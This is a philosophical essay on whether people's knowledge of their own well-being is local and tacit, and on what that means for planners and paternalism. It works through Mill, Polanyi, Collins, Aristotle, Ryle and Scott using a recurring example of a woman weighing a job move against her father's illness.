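# Whether Knowledge of What Makes a Person's Life Go Well Is Local and Tacit

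## What it means for knowledge of a good life to be local and tacit

Philosophers use "well-being" to mean how well a life goes for the person who lives it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* distinguishes it from moral goodness and from beauty, since a painting may be good even though nothing is good for the painting. Many writers, John Stuart Mill among them, have held that people know things about their own well-being that nobody else knows. On this view, much of that knowledge is local, meaning that it concerns particular circumstances and is held by the people in them. Much of it is also tacit, meaning that people use it but cannot fully put it into words. A planner here is anyone who uses collected information to decide for many people, such as a state, an agency, or the operator of an algorithm. If this view is right, planners lack knowledge that good decisions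 require. Other writers doubt that outsiders are so badly placed to know what is good for someone, or that there is always something definite to know.

Suppose Ruth is forty-six and keeps the accounts of a small building firm. A larger company, four hours away by train, offers her a job at a third more pay. Her father, who lives ten minutes from her, has heart failure. She has two weeks to answer. To choose well, she would need to know at least the following.

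| What Ruth would need to know | How she stands to it |
|---|---|
| The new salary, the rents in the other city, her savings | She could state it |
| Her father's diagnosis and his medicines | She could state it |
| That she once promised him he would never go into a home | She could state it, though nobody has asked |
| How to hear on the telephone that he is having a bad day | She shows it only in what she does: she gets into the car |
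| What her free evenings are worth to her in money | She shows it by turning down overtime, but could not name a price |
| How much company she needs before she turns sour | She shows it in how she fills her weekends |
| How long her father will live | She does not know; his cardiologist has a better estimate |
| Whether she would like the new work | She does not know; someone who does it could tell her a good deal |
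| How she would feel in two years about having left, or having stayed | She does not know, and perhaps nobody does |

Someone who says that Ruth knows best about this decision may mean any of four things:

- She knows more about her own good than other people do.
- What she knows concerns particular circumstances.
- She cannot fully state what she knows.
- No planner could gather it and use it.

No item on this list follows from the one above it. Ruth may know better than anyone that professional standing means nothing to her, but that is a general fact about her, which would hold in any city and even if her father were in perfect health. Her bank balance is a particular and private circumstance, yet she can read it off a screen. *The tacit dimension and behavioural public policy* (Festré and Østbye, 2024) quotes at length a passage in which the economist Mario Rizzo makes the same point.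 Local knowledge, which Friedrich Hayek described as knowledge of "the particular circumstances of time and place", can be explicit, in which case its holder could put it into sentences, usually with some effort. It can also be tacit, in which case it passes between people through personal relationships, if at all.

A planner may also be able to learn what Ruth cannot state. She could not say how much company she needs, but her sister could count the evenings she spends alone and note her temper the next day. Conversely, knowledge that is easy to state can be hard to collect. Ruth's promise to her father takes one sentence to state, but a planner who tried to keep an up-to-date record of every such promise in a country would fail, because most people would not think to mention them and some would refuse. Tacitness is therefore one of several obstacles to collecting knowledge. There may also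 be too much of it, it may change too fast, or people may keep it to themselves.

### Polanyi on tacit knowing

The term "tacit knowledge" comes from Michael Polanyi, a physical chemist who became a philosopher. *Tacit Knowing* (Polanyi, 1962) begins with physical skills. A cyclist may have no idea how she keeps her balance, or an entirely wrong idea, and still ride without trouble. She must in some sense know how to make the small movements that keep her upright, since she makes them, but she cannot say what they are.

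Polanyi explained tacit knowledge in terms of attention. People know some things by attending to them, which he called focal knowing, and others by relying on them while attending to something else, which he called subsidiary knowing. A cyclist attends to the road and relies on her movements. She cannot examine those movements while relying on them in this way, and if she fixed her whole attention on them, she would wobble and stop. Similarly, a person who says the word "table" twenty times while listening closely to the sound loses the sense of what it means.

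Recognition works in the same way. Polanyi's later book *The Tacit Dimension* starts from the fact that "we can know more than we can tell". His example is that a person can pick out one face among a million but usually cannot say how. In the 1962 paper he described how the British police built up likenesses of suspects from a file of 550 slides of features such as eyes, lips and chins, though the resulting picture was still only one clue among others. Medical students learn the symptoms of a disease from a textbook, but the list is useless until they have practised at the bedside.

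In most of Polanyi's cases, the "cannot" in "cannot tell" is weaker than it sounds. He granted that a motion study may identify some of the movements in a skill. He did not think this counted against him, because a cyclist could ride before anyone had done the study and could not have said what it found. He added that such studies are always incomplete, since a learner who has mastered the separate movements must still discover how to coordinate them. So knowledge can be tacit for the person who has it even when an observer can find out a good part of it. Showing that planners cannot have the knowledge therefore takes a further argument.

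The person whose life is in question also has no special advantage in Polanyi's examples. Two of his standard cases, reading a mood in someone's face and diagnosing a patient, involve tacit knowledge about somebody else. Ruth's father may see that she is unhappy before she notices it herself, and be unable to say how he can tell.

Polanyi, however, went on to argue that all understanding is tacit, including the understanding of plain statements, and Festré and Østbye stress that for him all knowledge has a tacit component. In that wide sense Ruth's knowledge of her own good is tacit, but so is her grasp of a bank statement. The claim that her knowledge is tacit is interesting only in a narrower sense, where some of what she knows is hard to put into words and some is not.

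### Collins's three kinds

Harry Collins, a sociologist of science, came to the subject of tacit knowledge by studying how laboratories learned to build a new type of laser. In *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (2010), he divided tacit knowledge into three kinds according to what makes it hard to state.

Relational tacit knowledge is knowledge that people could state but have not stated. In *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, a reply to reviewers, Collins explains that people keep secrets and often do not realise what someone else needs to know. Ruth's promise to her father is of this kind. Somatic tacit knowledge is bodily skill, such as balancing on a bicycle, or the way Ruth gets her father out of a low chair without hurting either of them. Collective tacit knowledge, such as the rules of a language, belongs to a society, and Taber (2013), in *Personal or Collective Knowledge*, describes it as located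 in the society itself. Ruth relies on this kind of knowledge when she draws on her town's sense of how many visits a week make someone a good daughter. In Collins's own example, a machine can take over much of a master baker's work, but not the judgement of how far a loaf may depart from the ideal and still be acceptable.

Collins's three kinds of tacit knowledge differ in how hard they are to make explicit. People can put relational knowledge into words, a bit at a time, if someone asks the right questions. Science can in principle explain somatic knowledge. Collins sees no way to make collective knowledge explicit from what anyone knows now, though he declines to predict that there will never be one. He also observes that all three feel the same to the person who lacks them, and that they mostly occur together. This matters for arguments about well-being because when Ruth says "I can't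 explain it, you'd have to be here", she might be reporting something a patient interviewer could write down in an afternoon, or something no interviewer from outside her town would ever fully understand.

*Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms*, a critical essay on Collins's book, makes the main objection to his view. Polanyi had given a formula for staying on a bicycle, in which the rider corrects a given angle of imbalance by steering into a curve whose radius is proportional to the square of the speed divided by that angle. No human being can ride by this formula, but a robot with faster reactions might, and Collins concluded that this aspect of cycling is "not quite so tacit after all". The essay objects that what a robot can do doesn't change how a cyclist knows how to ride, so Collins is no longer describing anyone's knowledge, only the task. That seems correct, but it is less damaging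 for the present subject than it looks. Whether Ruth can state what she knows depends on her, but whether a planner could capture it depends on the task, and Collins's classification is more useful for that second question.

The essay's second point, that tacit knowledge must also be knowledge, is harder to set aside. Some of the laser builders copied a working design that had a short electrical lead, without knowing that the lead had to be short. According to the essay, this probably wasn't knowledge of any kind, because the leads were short as a result of copying and not of any sensitivity to length. People's habits may serve them well in the same way. Suppose that Ruth's Sunday lunches with her father do her good, but that she would have kept them up out of custom even if they had made her miserable. Then the habit is lucky, and it would be odd to credit her with knowing something about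 her own good. If she would instead have noticed that she was miserable and changed the habit, the case for calling it knowledge is much stronger.

### What there would be to know

What counts as knowing one's own good depends on what the good is. Parfit (1984), in *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best*, sorted theories of the good into three groups that philosophers still use.

Hedonists hold that a life goes well to the extent that it contains more pleasure than pain. To know what is good for her, Ruth would have to know how intense the pleasures and pains of each of the two futures would be, and how long they would last. She has direct access to what she feels now, but she can only forecast what she would feel in the other city, and she could be wrong.

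Desire theorists hold that a life goes well to the extent that the person gets what he or she wants. On this view, people can't tell how well their lives are going by introspection alone, even at present. Parfit imagines an exile who wanted above all to be a good parent and who will never learn that his children's lives have gone badly through his mistakes. On the version of the theory that counts all desires about one's own life, things have gone badly for him and he does not know it. Parfit also argues against adding up every fulfilled desire, since a drug that gave someone a strong craving each morning, always satisfied and never enjoyable, would then count as a benefit. He prefers "global" versions, which count only what a person wants for his or her life, or some part of it, as a whole. He would also count the preferences Ruth would have had in the life she did not choose, so judging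 how well her life goes requires a lot of knowledge. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a monk, raised in a monastery from early childhood, who turns down work as a cook or a gardener because he has no conception of either. Some desire theorists therefore appeal to what people would want if they were fully informed, which Ruth is not, because she has never lived in the other city.

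Objective-list theorists hold that certain things are good for people whether or not they want them. Parfit's examples include knowledge, the development of one's abilities and being a good parent. On this view, knowing one's good partly means knowing general truths about value, which people can reach only through reflective judgement. Ruth's neighbours can exercise that judgement as well as she can. Applying these truths still requires local knowledge, such as whether a particular job would develop her abilities or waste them. It does not follow that her neighbours may decide for her. As the Encyclopedia points out, a person can hold a very demanding view of the good life and still oppose all paternalism, meaning interference with people's choices for their own good.

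Within any of these theories, it helps to distinguish Ruth's ends, the means to them, and the weights she gives them. Her ends are what she wants or values for its own sake, such as her father's company while he lives and work that stretches her. She could name these without much trouble. The means are whatever would bring those ends about, and other people often know more about them than she does, for example about heart failure or what the new job involves from day to day. The weights are how much of one end she would give up for some amount of another, and she would probably find these hardest to put into words. She has turned down overtime, for example, without ever stating a rate of exchange between money and free time.

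Economists treated well-being as the satisfaction of preferences and took people's choices to reveal those preferences. Someone observing Ruth's choices could therefore learn something about how she weighs her concerns, even if she cannot put those weights into words. But she refused the overtime when her father was well, and she may weigh an evening quite differently now. Which of her concerns count as ends also depends on the theory of well-being. For a hedonist, her father's company is good for Ruth because of how it feels, while an objective-list theorist may count it as good for her in itself.

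### Life satisfaction and correlation

The most common measure researchers use to test claims about well-being is life satisfaction, a person's own overall rating of his or her life. The OECD's *Measuring subjective well-being* (2025) reports that by 2023 close to 90 per cent of the countries in the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich states, collected it in national household surveys. The OECD's *Core and extended survey modules* (2025) recommends asking, "Overall, how satisfied are you with life as a whole these days?" People answer from 0, "not at all satisfied", to 10, "completely satisfied", and statisticians report the average and the share who answer 4 or below. The answer is a judgement about one's life, which the OECD distinguishes from feelings at a given time and from the sense that what one does is worthwhile. Life satisfaction does not fit neatly into Parfit's three families,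 though a working paper from the Happier Lives Institute argues that treating it as well-being itself amounts to a global desire theory. Researchers use a correlation, r, to measure how closely the ratings move together with something else, such as income or a computer's prediction. It runs from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no linear relation. The square of r is the share of the variance, a measure of how much people's answers differ, that a linear prediction accounts for. If a prediction of life satisfaction correlates at 0.3 with people's actual answers, it accounts for 0.09, or 9 per cent, of the variance. If the answers have a standard deviation of 2 points, guessing the average for everyone would typically miss by about 2 points, and using the prediction would reduce the typical miss to about 1.9.

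## Mill's argument that each person is the best judge of their own interests

Mill, in *On Liberty* (1859), held that society may force an adult to do something, whether by law or by the pressure of public opinion, only to prevent harm to other people. It may argue or plead with him for his own good, but it may not compel him. Philosophers call this rule the liberty principle. Much of the case for it in chapter 4 of the book concerns what people know about themselves, and the steps are roughly these:

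1. Each adult is the person most interested in his or her own well-being. Other people's interest in it is trifling by comparison, except where there is strong personal attachment, and society's is slight and indirect.
2. Even quite ordinary people have "means of knowledge immeasurably surpassing" anyone else's when it comes to their own feelings and circumstances.
3. When society overrules people's judgement in matters that concern only themselves, it has to go on general presumptions about what is good for people.
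4. Those presumptions may be false. Even when they are true, people who see a case only from outside are as likely as not to misapply them.
5. So letting others force people towards their supposed good does far more harm than the mistakes people make against advice and warning.
6. So each adult should be the final judge in his or her own concerns.

The claim that people are the most interested in their own well-being concerns motive, since "interested" here means having a stake. If an official gives Ruth the wrong answer about the job, she has to live with it for years, while the official is barely affected. The claims about means of knowledge and general presumptions concern what she and the official know. The two are connected because people tend to find out more about what they care about. Turner (2020), in *The Arguments of On Liberty*, reads Mill as treating a person's greater interest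 as a sign of greater competence for this reason.

Later in the chapter Mill gives what he calls the strongest argument against interfering with purely personal conduct: when the public interferes, "the odds are that it interferes wrongly, and in the wrong place". At best, he says, the majority are guessing at what is good for other people, and often they consider only their own preferences. This argument could hold even if there were considerable evidence that people know themselves badly, provided that those who would overrule them are careless or self-serving enough.

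Mill claims that ordinary people have better means of knowing their own feelings and circumstances than anyone else does, but people do not always use those means. Ruth is better placed than anyone to notice that overtime leaves her short-tempered, but she may never have connected the two. The claim also covers only the feelings she has now and the circumstances she is in, so it does not extend to what the new work is like from day to day. Her advantage is greater for feelings than for circumstances. Nobody else feels her loneliness, but people close to her can learn her circumstances, and her father lives ten minutes away. The argument is therefore strong against a distant official and weaker against her family, though Mill meant his conclusion to apply to a single person as much as to any number.

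The argument also assumes, though Mill does not say so here, that people's feelings and circumstances determine most of what is good for them. If hedonism is true, they determine nearly all of it, but they do not on an objective-list theory, where general truths about value also matter.

### Always or usually

These steps do not show that people are always the best judges of their own good. Mill writes of likelihoods and assumes that people will make mistakes. In his economics textbook, *Principles of Political Economy*, he calls the maxim "unquestionably sound as a general rule" and then lists several large exceptions. Yet the liberty principle has no exceptions for competent adults, and *On Liberty* calls a person's independence in his own concerns "absolute". It is not obvious how a claim about what is usually true could support a rule that always holds, especially for Mill, who as a utilitarian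 judged rules by their effects on well-being.

Turner argues that Mill's absolute rule against interference rests on competence. On his reading, Mill believed that a rational adult is always more likely than anyone else to decide well about his or her own good. Such a person will sometimes be wrong, but handing the decision to a less competent judge would always be irrational. Many readers have instead looked for the basis of the rule in chapter 3, on individuality, where Mill praises people who develop characters of their own. Turner thinks this is a mistake. Individuality is one good among others, and a utilitarian could trade it for something better in a particular case, so it supports only a presumption against interference.

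Turner's evidence is that Mill reasoned the same way elsewhere. Mill wanted local authorities to run all purely local business because central government lacked detailed knowledge of local people and things. In an 1865 letter he wrote that no country should interfere in the internal affairs of a civilised one, because it "has no chance of properly understanding" them. His proposal to give educated people extra votes follows the same policy of giving each decision to whoever is most competent to make it, though it looks illiberal beside *On Liberty*.

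This explains why the rule is absolute, but it leaves Mill relying on a very strong claim, which Turner himself calls contentious. Mill might need only the weaker claim that people are usually the best judges of their own good and that outsiders cannot tell in advance who is about to misjudge it. In that case, a rule with no exceptions could still work better than a power to make exceptions. Mill's remark about the odds fits this weaker claim at least as well. But both claims are empirical and could turn out to be false. Turner believes that Mill could give up the absolute rule in light of modern psychology and behavioural economics and still keep his other arguments for liberty, including the one from individuality.

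### Finding out by living

In chapter 3 Mill says there should be "different experiments of living", so that people can test the worth of different ways of life in practice. He also thinks customs are evidence of what other people's experience has taught them, and that someone starting out in life should give them some weight. But their experience may have been too narrow, or they may have misread it. Even if they read it correctly, the lesson may not suit someone whose character or circumstances are unusual. Mill compares choosing a life to buying a coat or a pair of boots, which will fit only if they are made to measure or the buyer has a whole warehouse to choose from.

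If people need experiments to discover what is good for them, they seem not to know it already. The two chapters are consistent if the advantage Mill claims for the individual lies mainly in judging the results. A man who doesn't know his shoe size can still feel his boots pinch. Ruth may be unable to say now whether she would be happy in the other city, and still be the first to know after six months there. This is one reason "means of knowledge" suits Mill's purposes better than "knowledge" would have.

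On this reading, the argument supports people's freedom to change course more than it supports trusting their first choice. Mill says something close to this in the *Principles*, where he accepts the presumption in favour of a person's own judgement only when that judgement comes from actual, and especially present, experience. Ruth has two weeks to answer and has never lived anywhere else, so by Mill's standard her judgement about the move deserves less trust now than it would after a trial. If her present employer kept her post open for a year, she could try the move, and her judgement would deserve more trust. Some parts of her decision allow no trial, such as whether to be near her father during his final illness.

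Chapter 3 creates another difficulty for chapter 4. Mill complains that most of his contemporaries conform so thoroughly that it "does not occur to them to have any inclination, except for what is customary". If that is true, the most ordinary man or woman has few inclinations to know about. Mill could answer that other people would know even less about what might suit such a person, and that only practice in choosing will give people inclinations of their own. The answer is reasonable, but its second half explains how people come to have a good of their own and doesn't show that they know it better than others do.

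Experiments also give outsiders better general presumptions to work with as the results accumulate, and Mill hopes that over time they will show which new ways of living deserve to become customs. He imagines an opponent who says that drunkenness, gambling and idleness have been tried since the beginning of the world and have failed. Mill does not claim in reply that the heavy drinker has found a life that suits him. He responds mostly by criticising the public, which rarely consults universal experience before it interferes and has had each person's whole childhood to make them capable of rational conduct.

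### Children and colonial subjects

Mill's liberty principle does not apply to children, who need protection from their own actions. Mill also excludes "backward states of society", whose people he compares to children. "Despotism is a legitimate mode of government in dealing with barbarians," he writes, as long as it aims at their improvement and achieves it. He thinks liberty becomes appropriate once people can improve through free and equal discussion.

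Mill worked for the East India Company for thirty-five years, so this remark bore directly on his work. In *Liberalism and Empire* (1999), Uday Singh Mehta criticised Mill and other liberal thinkers for treating colonised peoples as children. The exclusion is also hard to reconcile with Mill's argument from knowledge. A farmer in Bengal knew his own feelings and fields far better than a Company official did, and the gap was probably wider than that between a London clerk and a Whitehall civil servant. The official's general presumptions were more likely to be wrong because they came from another country. In his 1865 letter, Mill argued that foreigners should keep out of a civilised country's affairs because they lack understanding, and that reason applies at least as strongly to British rule in India.

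The capacity to improve through discussion differs from knowledge of one's own good. Mill may have thought that despotism would in time give people a better good than the one they knew. If so, he was willing to set aside their superior local knowledge for the sake of improvement, and he needed a reason other than local knowledge for not doing the same in England.

Mill was more careful about women than about colonial subjects. Reformers of factory law wanted to protect women by limiting their working hours along with children's. Mill objected that women are as capable as men of managing their own concerns, and that their unjust position held them back, including laws that gave a wife's earnings to her husband. He thought the remedy was to change those laws. He saw that people without power can look incapable when they are not, but he did not apply this idea to colonial subjects.

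### Buyers who cannot judge and promises for life

Book V, chapter 11 of the *Principles* is about when governments should leave people alone. Mill first distinguishes commanding or forbidding something from giving advice or offering a government service, such as a school or a hospital, while leaving people free to go elsewhere. The second kind of intervention needs much less justification, though compulsory taxes still have to pay for it.

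Mill then argues that buyers can generally judge goods that meet a physical want or please a taste, because "there is no appeal from the person who feels" the want. They are less able to judge education, because people who lack it often do not miss it, and someone who has never had a good education cannot recognise one. If education were left to the market, schools might supply what parents ask for, which could be quite unlike what their children need. So he thinks a government may offer better teaching than most people would demand, as long as it claims no monopoly and neither compels nor bribes anyone to use its schools. It may also require parents to have their children taught the basics, since the parents are deciding for someone else.

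Mill makes another exception for people who try to decide irrevocably now what will be good for them in the distant future. When people stay with something they are free to leave, that is some evidence that it suits them, but staying proves nothing if they have bound themselves for life, perhaps when young and with little idea of what they were undertaking. Mill therefore thinks the law should be very reluctant to enforce such contracts, above all marriage. *On Liberty* applies the same reasoning to selling oneself into slavery. A voluntary choice is evidence that what someone chooses is desirable to them, "or at least endurable", but slaves can make no further choices that would confirm or correct the first.

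Mill also describes cases in which law helps people act on their own judgement. Suppose every worker in a trade would be better off with a nine-hour day if all the others kept to it. Each could still earn more by working ten hours, so an agreement to work nine would collapse unless the law enforced it. A government that enforced it would be acting on the workers' own view of their interests, though Mill says explicitly that he is not recommending this particular law.

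Hardly any of these exceptions allow a government to force a competent adult to do something for their own good. It may offer a school, or decline to enforce a contract. Mill can therefore admit that adults misjudge their interests and still keep the liberty principle, but then the principle cannot depend only on their being the best judges. The admission about education is also a large one, because *On Liberty* makes the development of one's character a central part of well-being, and the *Principles* says that this is where people are least able to judge what they need.

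Mill's view of taxes on alcohol is less straightforward. In *On Liberty* he argues that taxing drink purely to make it harder to get differs only in degree from banning it. But the state must raise money somehow, and he thinks it should first tax goods it considers harmful beyond a very moderate quantity. A finance minister who follows this advice acts on a general presumption about what is good for drinkers.

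### The competent judges

Mill's *Utilitarianism* (1861) gives experienced people a more direct role in judging what is good. Mill believed that pleasures differ in quality as well as amount, so he needed a way to tell which are better. Gibbs (1986), in *Higher and Lower Pleasures*, explains that for Mill only the feelings and judgement of experienced and competent assessors can measure quality or amount. When two pleasures are compared, Mill counts the preferences of only people who know both pleasures well, and if all or almost all of them decidedly prefer one, that one is more desirable.

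Suppose that Ruth prefers quiz shows and has never listened to serious music or wanted to. According to chapter 4 of *On Liberty*, she knows her own feelings better than anyone else does. But by Mill's test for comparing pleasures, people who have enjoyed both can tell her which is better, and her own preference does not count. Mill says that experienced people who go back to lower pleasures have lost the capacity for the higher ones, often through lack of time or opportunity. Critics have found this explanation too convenient, because it lets him discount most of the judges who disagree.

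The two doctrines conflict less than they seem to. The test ranks kinds of pleasure in general, so someone who accepts the ranking may still doubt whether a given pleasure would suit Ruth, whose evenings are taken up with her father. The judges may advise her, which *On Liberty* encourages, but the test gives them no power to compel her. Experience also qualifies a person to judge under both doctrines, in line with Mill's rule in the *Principles* that a person's judgement about the future deserves little trust when nothing in their experience supports it.

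Some conflict remains. If the judges' ranking holds for everyone, people who have never met Ruth can know something important about her good that she does not. She is still the authority on what she feels and on how a pleasure would fit into her life, but she would do better to ask others which pleasures are worth more.

### Stephen, Hart and Goodin

James Fitzjames Stephen, an English judge who had served in the government of India, attacked Mill in *Liberty, Equality, Fraternity* (1873). Mill had named Charlemagne and the Mughal emperor Akbar as rulers whom peoples he considered backward would be lucky to have. Stephen asked why, if Akbar could coerce Indian nobles for their own good, educated Englishmen should not coerce an ignorant English shopkeeper. He judged any compulsion by whether its aim was good, whether it would achieve that aim, and whether its harm would outweigh the good.

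Mill could answer that force is unnecessary because discussion works on the shopkeeper. Stephen would reply that discussion doesn't work on everyone and that maturity comes in degrees. Mill's better argument is that the public has a poor record when it interferes. The people deciding which shopkeepers needed coercion would be other Englishmen, who have their own prejudices and know little about the shopkeeper's life. This is a good reason to distrust a general power to improve people, but a weaker objection to narrow laws about matters in which people hardly differ. A seat belt law, for example, relies on a general presumption, but one that is wrong for very few people.

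The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart shared Mill's opposition to enforcing morality, but in *Law, Liberty, and Morality* (1963) he thought Mill had taken his dislike of paternalism much too far. People may choose without thinking, to satisfy a passing desire, or under pressures too subtle for a court to detect. Hart suggested that Mill's ordinary adult was too much like a middle-aged man with settled desires who knows what he wants and goes after it. Psychologists and economists have since documented many such errors.

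Mill had allowed for some of Hart's objection. In chapter 5 of *On Liberty* he says that anyone may stop a man from stepping onto an unsafe bridge if there is no time to warn him, since he does not want to fall into the river. That covers ignorance, and Mill would extend it to people who are too agitated to think, but it does not cover Hart's more troubling cases, which are permanent features of normal adults. If Mill treated those as exceptions too, most people would fall under them. Hart's list, however, hardly challenges what Mill says about people's access to their own feelings. A woman may know that cigarettes make her miserable and still light another, so the objection weakens Mill's inference that people with better means of knowing their interests will choose better.

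*Liberalism and the Best-Judge Principle* (1990), by the political theorist Robert Goodin, examines the assumption behind Mill's argument. In *Permissible Paternalism* (1991), Goodin argued that officials may sometimes respect people's own preferences better than people do themselves. Many smokers, for example, wish they did not want to smoke. An official who makes cigarettes harder to get helps them resist a craving they would rather not have, and needs no insight into their feelings beyond what they have said.

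This is harder for Mill to answer, because it makes individuals the authority on their own good and still allows someone else to act on what they say. He could reply that the official has heard from smokers in general, and that a tax also falls on those who are content to smoke. The reply is sound, but only for measures that treat everyone alike. It does not apply to a scheme that smokers join by choice, such as a register of people whom shops must refuse to serve, and Mill would have no reason to oppose such a scheme as long as they could leave it.

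### Privileged access without tacitness

Mill's argument requires people to have privileged access to their own feelings, meaning a way of finding out about them that nobody else has. It does not require this knowledge to be tacit. Even if Ruth could put everything she knows about herself into clear sentences, she would still know it first, and an official who had never spoken to her would know none of it, so everything in Mill's second step would still be true.

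If Ruth could state all of this knowledge, however, the official could get it by asking her. Mill would not object if the official then did as she wished. But the official might instead combine her answers with the cardiologist's estimate of how long her father will live and a report on the new job from someone who does it, and reach a different conclusion from hers. The official would then know everything relevant that she knows, and more. Mill could still object that Ruth cares more about getting the answer right and that officials would misuse the power to overrule her, but he could no longer argue that she knows more. If part of what she knows is tacit, her answers will leave that part out, however carefully the official questions her.

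## Living well as know-how: practical wisdom and mētis

Ruth may be unable to tell the official everything she knows, partly because living well may be a skill. Philosophers distinguish knowing how to do something, or know-how, from knowing that something is true. A good swimmer may have little to say about swimming, and someone who has read every book about it may still sink. If living well is like swimming, the official could record every true thing Ruth can say about her life and still not know how to run it.

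Her evenings make this plausible. Her father always says on the phone that he is fine. Sometimes she should drive over anyway, but at other times a visit would make him feel like an invalid. She judged this badly in the first year of his illness and judges it well now, though she has learned no new general truth about old men or heart failure, and no two evenings are quite alike. The rule "Go when he needs you" is true but doesn't help her, because she still has to tell when he needs her.

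### Aristotle on experience and particulars

In the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle called the ability to choose well in such cases practical wisdom, or phronesis. He defined it as "a true and reasoned state of capacity to act" with regard to what is good or bad for human beings. People who have it deliberate well about the good life in general, not only about some part of it such as health. He distinguished it from scientific knowledge, which concerns things that cannot be otherwise and that a teacher can prove to a pupil.

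Aristotle uses diet to show why knowledge of particulars matters. Someone who knows that light meats are wholesome, but not which meats are light, will not make anybody healthy, while someone who knows only that chicken is wholesome is more likely to succeed. He thinks it is best to have both kinds of knowledge, but that a person who can have only one should prefer knowledge of particulars.

Aristotle says that some young people excel at geometry but none have practical wisdom, because it requires familiarity with particulars, which comes from experience and takes time. He holds that the last step in a practical decision rests on no further argument and is a kind of perception, like seeing that a figure is a triangle. He therefore advises people to heed the unproved sayings of the old and experienced as much as they heed proofs, "because experience has given them an eye".

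Practical wisdom is only partly tacit, however. Aristotle calls it a reasoned state and contrasts good deliberation, which is slow, with quick guessing. Ruth could tell an official many of her reasons for visiting on a given night, but she could not pass on her ability to recognize when she should visit.

### Ryle's regress and a reply to it

The Oxford philosopher Gilbert Ryle gave a more general argument in his lecture *Knowing How and Knowing That*, published in 1946. He opposed the view that acting intelligently always means first considering some truth or rule and then acting on it. His argument runs as follows:

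1. Suppose that every intelligent action must follow an act of considering a relevant truth.
2. Considering is itself something people do, and they can do it intelligently or stupidly, for instance by picking a truth that has no bearing on the case.
3. So an intelligent act of considering must follow an earlier act of considering, which must follow another, without end.
4. Nobody could complete such a series, yet people do act intelligently.
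5. So some intelligent action does not depend on considering a truth first.

Suppose Ruth adopts the rule of visiting her father when he sounds breathless. She still has to judge whether he sounds breathless enough, and applying a second rule about breathlessness would take the same kind of judgement. Ryle also imagined a strong chess player who teaches a friend every maxim he can think of. The friend can recite them all but still plays badly.

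Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson replied in *Knowing How* (2001) that know-how is knowledge of facts. The regress refutes only the claim that people must consider a fact before using it, and people constantly use facts without doing so. A woman who turns a doorknob knows that turning it will open the door, but she rarely thinks about it. On their account, someone who knows how to ride a bicycle knows that a particular way of riding is a way for her to ride. They point out that "she knows how to ride" has the same grammar as "she knows where to park", which plainly reports knowledge of a fact.

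This would not make the knowledge much easier to pass on. A beginner could watch a cyclist, truly believe "that is a way for me to ride", and fall off. Stanley and Williamson say that the cyclist knows the same fact under a "practical mode of presentation", which means roughly that she thinks of the way of riding as a rider does, not as a spectator does. The philosopher John Koethe objected in 2002 that only someone who already has the know-how could think of it in that way. Whether or not he is right, an official who writes the fact down gets the spectator's version. Ruth's knowledge of how to sit with her father may be knowledge of a fact, but if she can express it only by saying "like this" and demonstrating, a questionnaire will not record it.

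Stanley and Williamson's theory does weaken her position in another respect, because it separates know-how from ability. They hold that a pianist who loses her arms still knows how to play, and that a ski instructor may know how to do a stunt she cannot perform. By the same reasoning, an aunt who never managed to leave home might know how Ruth should go about it.

### Oakeshott and Scott on what rules leave out

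In his essay *Rationalism in Politics* (1947), the political philosopher Michael Oakeshott argued that every activity requires two kinds of knowledge. Technical knowledge consists of rules that people can write down and learn by heart, like the recipes in a cookery book. Practical knowledge exists only in use, and people pick it up by working alongside someone who has it. Oakeshott held that rules are "mere abridgements of the activity itself", made by people who could already do it. He rejected what he called rationalism, the belief that only technical knowledge is knowledge.

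The political scientist James Scott, in *Seeing Like a State* (1998), took up this idea to explain why large state schemes fail. He argues that Soviet collective farms and the forced resettlement of Tanzanian villagers both depended on informal practices that the plans ignored or banned. In chapter 9, he calls the practical skill behind them mētis, a Greek word for the cunning for which Odysseus was famous. People acquire mētis through experience in situations that are broadly similar but never identical, and it is hard to write down as rules.

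Scott's opening example is the legend that Squanto told the first European settlers in New England to plant maize when the oak leaves were the size of a squirrel's ear. Scott thinks the advice relies on a sequence of spring events, in which the skunk cabbage comes up, the willows leaf, the red-winged blackbird returns and the first mayflies hatch. The dates vary from year to year, but the events almost always come in the same order. A careful planter who saw the oak leaves without the other signs might wait a little longer.

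A farmer's almanac instead gives a planting date, such as 20 May. But the right date differs between southern Connecticut and Vermont, and between a valley and the north-facing slope above it. The publisher also picks a late date to avoid blame for a ruined crop, so farmers lose part of the growing season. A scientist could use temperatures. The mathematician Adolphe Quetelet calculated that the lilacs in Brussels bloom when the squares of the mean daily temperatures since the last frost add up to a certain figure. Scott accepts that this is knowledge, and probably accurate, but he doubts that it is practical.

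The example illustrates most of his reasons for thinking that codifying mētis loses part of it. A written rule keeps one sign and drops the others that might have corrected it. Its units are the same everywhere, so someone has to adapt it to a particular field and spring. It cannot specify when people should set it aside. It stays fixed while the people who practise the skill keep learning. The people who write rules also have their own purposes, as the almanac's publisher did.

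The evidence for these losses is mixed. The maize story is a legend, and Scott infers the role of the other signs from what he knows of similar practices. The maxim fits in a single sentence and, by his account, works wherever temperate North America has oaks and squirrels. Kahneman and Klein describe a better-documented case in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009). Nurses in neonatal intensive care could spot dangerous infections before blood tests came back positive, but at first they could not say how. Researchers asked them about particular incidents and identified a range of cues. Some were missing from the medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs in adults. One of the researchers later helped confirm the findings at another hospital and develop a course to teach new nurses these cues.

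Codifying a skill may even improve on it. Kahneman and Klein also describe a study in which Lewis Goldberg asked 29 clinicians to judge from test scores whether patients were psychotic or neurotic. For each clinician, he fitted a formula that predicted the clinician's judgements from the scores. On new cases, the formulas were almost always more accurate than the clinicians they imitated, because the clinicians were inconsistent. But the clinicians all worked from the same eleven scores, so the formulas had access to every cue the clinicians did. Scott's argument is strongest in cases like Ruth's, where nobody has a list of the relevant cues. She listens to her father's breathing, notices what he avoids mentioning, and knows what he was like last week.

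### What would count as a harvest

Scott says the test of mētis is practical success, such as whether the ship arrived or the harvest was abundant. Farmers who plant too early find out within weeks, so they can do better next spring, and their neighbours can see who farms well. Without such a test, people could not tell mētis from habits that merely feel like skill.

A good harvest shows a farmer's skill, but it is harder to say what result would show that someone has lived well. One reason, according to Aristotle, is that making has an end apart from the making, while good action is its own end. A potter can look at the finished bowl, but Ruth's kindness to her father produces no separate thing that shows whether she has lived well.

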